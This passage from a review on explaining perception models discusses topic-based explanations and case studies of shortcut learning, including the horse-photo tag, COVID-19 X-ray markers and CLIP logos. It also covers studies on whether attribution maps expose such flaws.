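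Even when a topic model is used only to describe sensor data, its topics depend on how the analyst turns readings into "words". Freedman and Zilberstein (2017), in *Does the Human's Representation Matter for Unsupervised Activity Recognition?*, illustrate this with a person who lifts a box and puts it down. If each distinct posture is a word, the sequence might be 1 2 3 2 1, because the arms pass through the same positions on the way down. If each distinct movement is a word, lowering differs from lifting and the sequence becomes 1 2 3 4 5. A topic model could therefore group the same recording differently under each encoding. Encoding only movements also omits the body's position, so raising an arm from the side to the front looks the same as raising it from the front to above the head. Freedman and Zilberstein argue from examples and do not measure how often the topics change.

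A topic model can describe data well without explaining a classifier trained on that data. Suppose a topic model finds a hum and a knock in recordings of factory machines. One classifier detects faulty bearings by the knock. Another relies on the hum, because most of the faulty bearings in its training data came from one noisy machine. The topic model gives the same topics for both classifiers because it uses neither of them to produce the topics. Even if the topics are accurate and easy to recognise, a reader cannot tell from them which classifier will fail in a different factory.

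Extracting topics from the classifier's embeddings ties them more closely to the model. Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from six large ECG models. On a collection of 100,000 ECGs, the autoencoders reproduced between 95.5% and 99.0% of the variance in the embeddings. However, the average similarity of matched topics from different training runs was only 0.29 to 0.38. The correlation between each of 49 clinical measurements and its best-matching topic averaged 0.26 to 0.32, depending on the model. The model whose embeddings were easiest to reconstruct was not the one whose topics best matched the measurements. *CADENCE* (2026) also extracts topics from an ECG model, to identify the physiological concepts it has learned. Both projects study what a model encodes, which may include information it doesn't use for a diagnosis.

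*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around the same distinction. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the signals instead of the embeddings, but also requires that the classifier give the same output for the rebuilt signal as for the original. Two further loss terms train the autoencoder on changes to its topics that alter the output, and on new combinations of topics.

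On artificial signals with known evidence, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.521 for locating the evidence, while the full method scored 0.741. Leaving out only the requirement about the classifier's output reduced the full method's score to 0.531. When the topics marked as relevant in the explanation were removed, the average squared change in the classifier's output was 1.21 with the ordinary autoencoder and 2.12 with the full method.

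The full method's two scores also appear in *TimeSAE* as results for a dataset of electricity measurements, so one of the tables may contain an error. A larger change in output can also come from an off-distribution signal, although rebuilding the signal from the remaining topics should distort it less than setting readings to zero. The comparison still supports the distinction, because the ordinary autoencoder was trained to represent the signals without any information from the classifier.

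## Cases in which explanations hid or exposed a model's errors

A perception model can score well on test images by using a cue unrelated to the task, as long as the cue appears in both the training and test images. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or spurious signal, and they call the resulting success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Accuracy on such test images cannot reveal a shortcut, so people often use explanations to look for one.

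The best-known studies of this kind used attribution maps, not topics learned without labels. One also tested TCAV, but with human-defined concepts.

### A tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image features statistically. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. They recognised horses with excellent accuracy, but layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different maps for some images. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

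The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the map had located the evidence the older classifier was using.

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps automatically:

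1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link similar maps, and use spectral clustering to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If there were k completely separate groups, the k smallest eigenvalues would be zero and the next would be positive, so a large gap suggests distinct groups.
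5. Show the groups to a person.

The older classifier's maps for horses formed four groups. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. This result is mainly a check that the method works, because the researchers already knew about the tag.

SpRAy also showed that the neural network had learned to use image padding as evidence of an aeroplane, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had not noticed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers' software had padded the borders of the photographs. On aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing it had a strong effect on the network's output.

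Like a topic method, SpRAy finds recurring patterns without labels for them, but it searches attribution maps instead of embeddings. It therefore groups evidence largely by location, which is probably why the same tag formed two groups. A cue that appeared in a different place in every photograph might form no group. A topic could still capture that cue if the network's embeddings represented it the same way wherever it appeared.

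### COVID-19 classifiers and marks on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup with positive X-rays from a public collection assembled largely from scientific publications and negative ones from a single American hospital.

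The resulting classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, so DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect shortcuts before they looked at any explanation. They used Expected Gradients to identify them. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. Other maps highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

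The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the density of the lungs, as the disease does, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. These changes show how the two collections differed, but the classifiers did not necessarily use the same differences. However, the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the changes must have included much of the evidence they relied on.

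The strongest evidence came from editing the X-rays directly. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These cues can therefore have a very large effect, but the figures come from individual images and don't establish its typical size.

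Testing a classifier on images from new hospitals does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, just as well in images from other hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still perform well on the new images. They concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), made a stronger claim about the published version, saying it showed that such models relied on shortcuts "rather than learning genuine medical pathology". The generative networks' changes to the lungs suggest that genuine signs of the disease were available too.

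Some shortcuts have no particular location in an image, so an attribution map is unlikely to reveal them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If a detector can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Because the detectors test only the dataset, they cannot show whether a particular classifier uses the shortcut.

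### Flaws inherited from models trained without labels

Many developers now add a small classifier to embeddings from a large model trained without task labels, rather than training one from scratch. A flaw in the large model can therefore spread to every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of an article published in 2025, looked for such flaws.

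Their first case was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on its embeddings had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every X-ray from the large hospital collection correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy X-rays from the smaller mixed collection, or about ten of the 25 in the test set.

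An embedding model has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between two images instead. If the images have embeddings h and h′, their similarity is

h · h′ = Σₖ hₖ h′ₖ

The method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each feature value among the regions of its image. For every pair of regions, one from each image, it multiplies their shares of each feature and adds up the products over all features. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 in one X-ray, with 1.5 from printed text and 0.5 from the lungs, and a value of 1 in another, with 0.8 from text and 0.2 from the lungs. The feature contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the similarity between the X-rays. The two pieces of text account for 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 of this, and the two pairs of lungs for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

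In the example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, most of the similarity came from annotations printed on both images. This is consistent with the classifier's errors, because annotations would not help it separate sick from healthy patients within the mixed collection. But the two collections also differ in other ways that could have caused the errors.

BiLRP had shown that the original CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every test photograph, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% on the original photographs and 85.0% on those with the logo.

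Kauffmann and colleagues found a flaw in SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn by matching different crops of the same photograph. In pictures of people holding fish, similarity depended on the people and hardly at all on the fish. When every test photograph contained a person and the classes were rebalanced, the accuracy of fish classifiers built on these models fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The accuracy of a network trained with labels fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%. The researchers think cropping is responsible, because a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match two crops.

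Their last case shows that an attribution map can look reassuring without revealing a flaw in the model. They studied a system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of normal products. The attribution maps mostly highlighted the defects but also gave some importance to the background. To find out why, they rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to very fine, and divided the system's output among the waves as well as the pixels. Much of the background's importance came from the finest waves, which mostly represent noise.

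This suggested that the detector would fail if something removed the fine detail. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths fine detail instead of distorting it. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved. Blurring every input slightly, during both training and testing, almost eliminated the problem. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses embeddings, had the same weakness to a lesser degree, and blurring helped it too.

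Such flaws may be common. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it tested sometimes relied on the wrong evidence, each in a different way. It compared attribution maps with outlines of the defects, so it could not have detected reliance on fine detail within a defect.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

In all of these cases, specialists in explanation methods found a flaw. It is less clear whether an engineer who did not already suspect a flaw would find one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds.

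To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the planted class, and normal if fewer than 10% moved, whichever cue was added. They therefore knew the true explanation in advance, which is rarely possible with a real fault.

With the tag present, maps from the spurious models did highlight it. But so did maps from the normal models, which ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical:

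| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses the tag | Hand X-rays: model ignores the tag | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag, so an engineer who saw a bright tag could not have concluded that the model relied on it. The tag covers only a small part of the picture, so some of the similarity may come from the empty area around it. That would make the scores a poor guide to both true reliance and false alarms.

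If an engineer sees only images without the cue, even a perfectly faithful map will not reveal the shortcut, because it cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. The two models' maps did differ, with fairly low similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 for most methods. But separately trained models can differ for many reasons, and an engineer would not have a normal model for comparison.

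The blurred background was the hardest to detect. No attribution method revealed it reliably, even when the blur was present and the researchers knew about it.

TCAV, which tests for a named property instead of a location, detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues supplied them as concepts, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps. But it failed to detect the blur, even with "blur" as a concept. When they supplied only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the TCAV scores of spurious and normal models. The user must therefore think of the shortcut before TCAV can find it. A method that learns topics from embeddings does not have this requirement, but they did not test one.

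They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
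|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective without a warning, which is a little too harsh. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to keep a faulty model out of use.

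*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that, contrary to the general conclusion, some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation directly. Adebayo and colleagues used separate measures for maps, concepts and training images, which do not allow that comparison.

### Convincing heatmaps for wrong diagnoses

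Hospitals often check a diagnostic model by seeing whether its heatmaps highlight the disease. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues measured how well seven attribution methods highlight ten conditions commonly diagnosed on X-rays. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the results suggest that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, describes what appears to be the same comparison and reports that Grad-CAM did best, but that all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark.

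This is a good reason not to use heatmaps to locate disease, but as with other overlap tests, a poor match does not show that the maps are unfaithful.

In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined three classifiers on VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined abnormalities. They produced 1,528 attribution maps with Integrated Gradients, and even for correct predictions, the maps overlapped only modestly with the radiologists' outlines.

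When a classifier reported the wrong disease, its map often highlighted a real abnormality, and the concentration of importance there exceeded chance by 9.8%. A radiologist would see that the highlighted area was abnormal and might accept the diagnosis. The maps may still have been faithful, in which case the radiologist's mistake would be to infer from a correct location that the diagnosis was correct.

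Zain and colleagues also divided the classifiers' misses into "blind" ones and "attentive" ones, in which the map highlighted the relevant area but the classifier still missed the disease. For one classifier, 51.4% of misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The heart is large and appears in every chest X-ray, so a map could easily highlight it without the classifier having measured its size. One of the three classifiers narrowly failed a model-randomisation test, which makes its maps less trustworthy. The study used a single dataset and excluded three important findings, including collapsed lungs, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

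In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50 to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays using only 50 to 1,000 images. They warn of "hallucinated explanations", which look plausible but highlight features unrelated to the disease while the model remains highly confident.

Their examples do not quite show this. With 50 training images, the Grad-CAM maps were spread over uninformative areas near the edges, which should make a doctor suspicious. With 1,000 images, they concentrated on the central lungs and looked medically plausible. The model's average confidence was above 0.99 in both cases, so it did not indicate which maps looked reasonable.

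Sharma and colleagues tested the maps' faithfulness by deleting pixels. They report that faithfulness declines when training data are scarce, but their scores do not support this. Grad-CAM scored 0.0064 with 50 training images, 0.0269 with 100 and 0.0003 with 1,000, where higher is better. They acknowledge that the test is uninformative for the largest training set, because the model is so confident that deleting a fifth of the pixels hardly affects its output. The near-zero score therefore does not show that the plausible maps were wrong. The evidence against the maps from the smallest training set is stronger, since masking the highest-scoring pixels initially made the model more confident. But masked X-rays are unlike the training images, and a model trained on only 50 images may respond to them erratically. The study gives good reason not to trust a model's confidence, but it doesn't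 establish which evidence any of the models used.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Fault | Did the people examining the model suspect it? | Check beyond the explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag on horse photographs | No | Removed and added the tag | Found |
| Padding on aeroplane photographs | No | Changed the padding | Missed by hand, found by clustering |
| Markers on COVID-19 X-rays | Yes, in general terms | Tested other hospitals and swapped markers | Found |
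| Logos in CLIP's embeddings | Partly, from earlier work | Added logos and removed text features | Found |
| Fine detail in a defect detector | Not clear | Changed the resizing method | Found |
| Planted shortcuts in a dog classifier | Only if warned | None available to participants | Rejected only with TCAV and a warning |
| Wrong diagnoses on chest X-rays | Not applicable, as the true findings were known | Compared with radiologists' outlines | Maps often looked sound |

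Prior suspicion helped, but researchers found the horse tag and the aeroplane padding without it. Both cues appeared in many of the images they examined and had a distinct place in the picture. The planted blur had no distinct mark, and a map of an untagged X-ray could not show the tag. Investigators are more likely to find such cues if they examine many images from several sources and group the maps, instead of looking at a few typical examples.

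In each successful investigation, the researchers also tested what the explanation suggested might be wrong, by changing the suspected cue or running the model under new conditions and observing the output. Even in the horse case, the maps alone would not have been enough, because Adebayo and colleagues showed that a map can highlight a tag that the model ignores. Participants in their study could not edit the images, so their task was harder than that of an engineer with access to the model.

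Published successes probably make explanations look more reliable than they are, because researchers can report a shortcut that an explanation missed only if something else exposes it. These cases show that attribution maps can reveal serious faults, but not how often they do. Experiments with planted shortcuts are better for estimating that rate because the researchers know about every fault they planted, although an artificial tag may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

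All these investigations also assumed that nobody was trying to hide the fault. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* that people can alter models and inputs so that explanations look benign. Outside tests are especially important when the person supplying the explanation wants the model approved.

Most of this evidence comes from images. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, also lists connected devices whose models rely on noise from particular sensors.

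Topics might show why a classifier confuses two lung diseases when its maps highlight the same tissue for both. But TCAV's failure to detect blur shows that a method can name a property and still score its importance wrongly. CRAFT's explanation of the astronaut labelled "shovel" should therefore be checked in the same way as the horse tag, by replacing the trousers and the dirt separately in the photograph to see whether the label changes.
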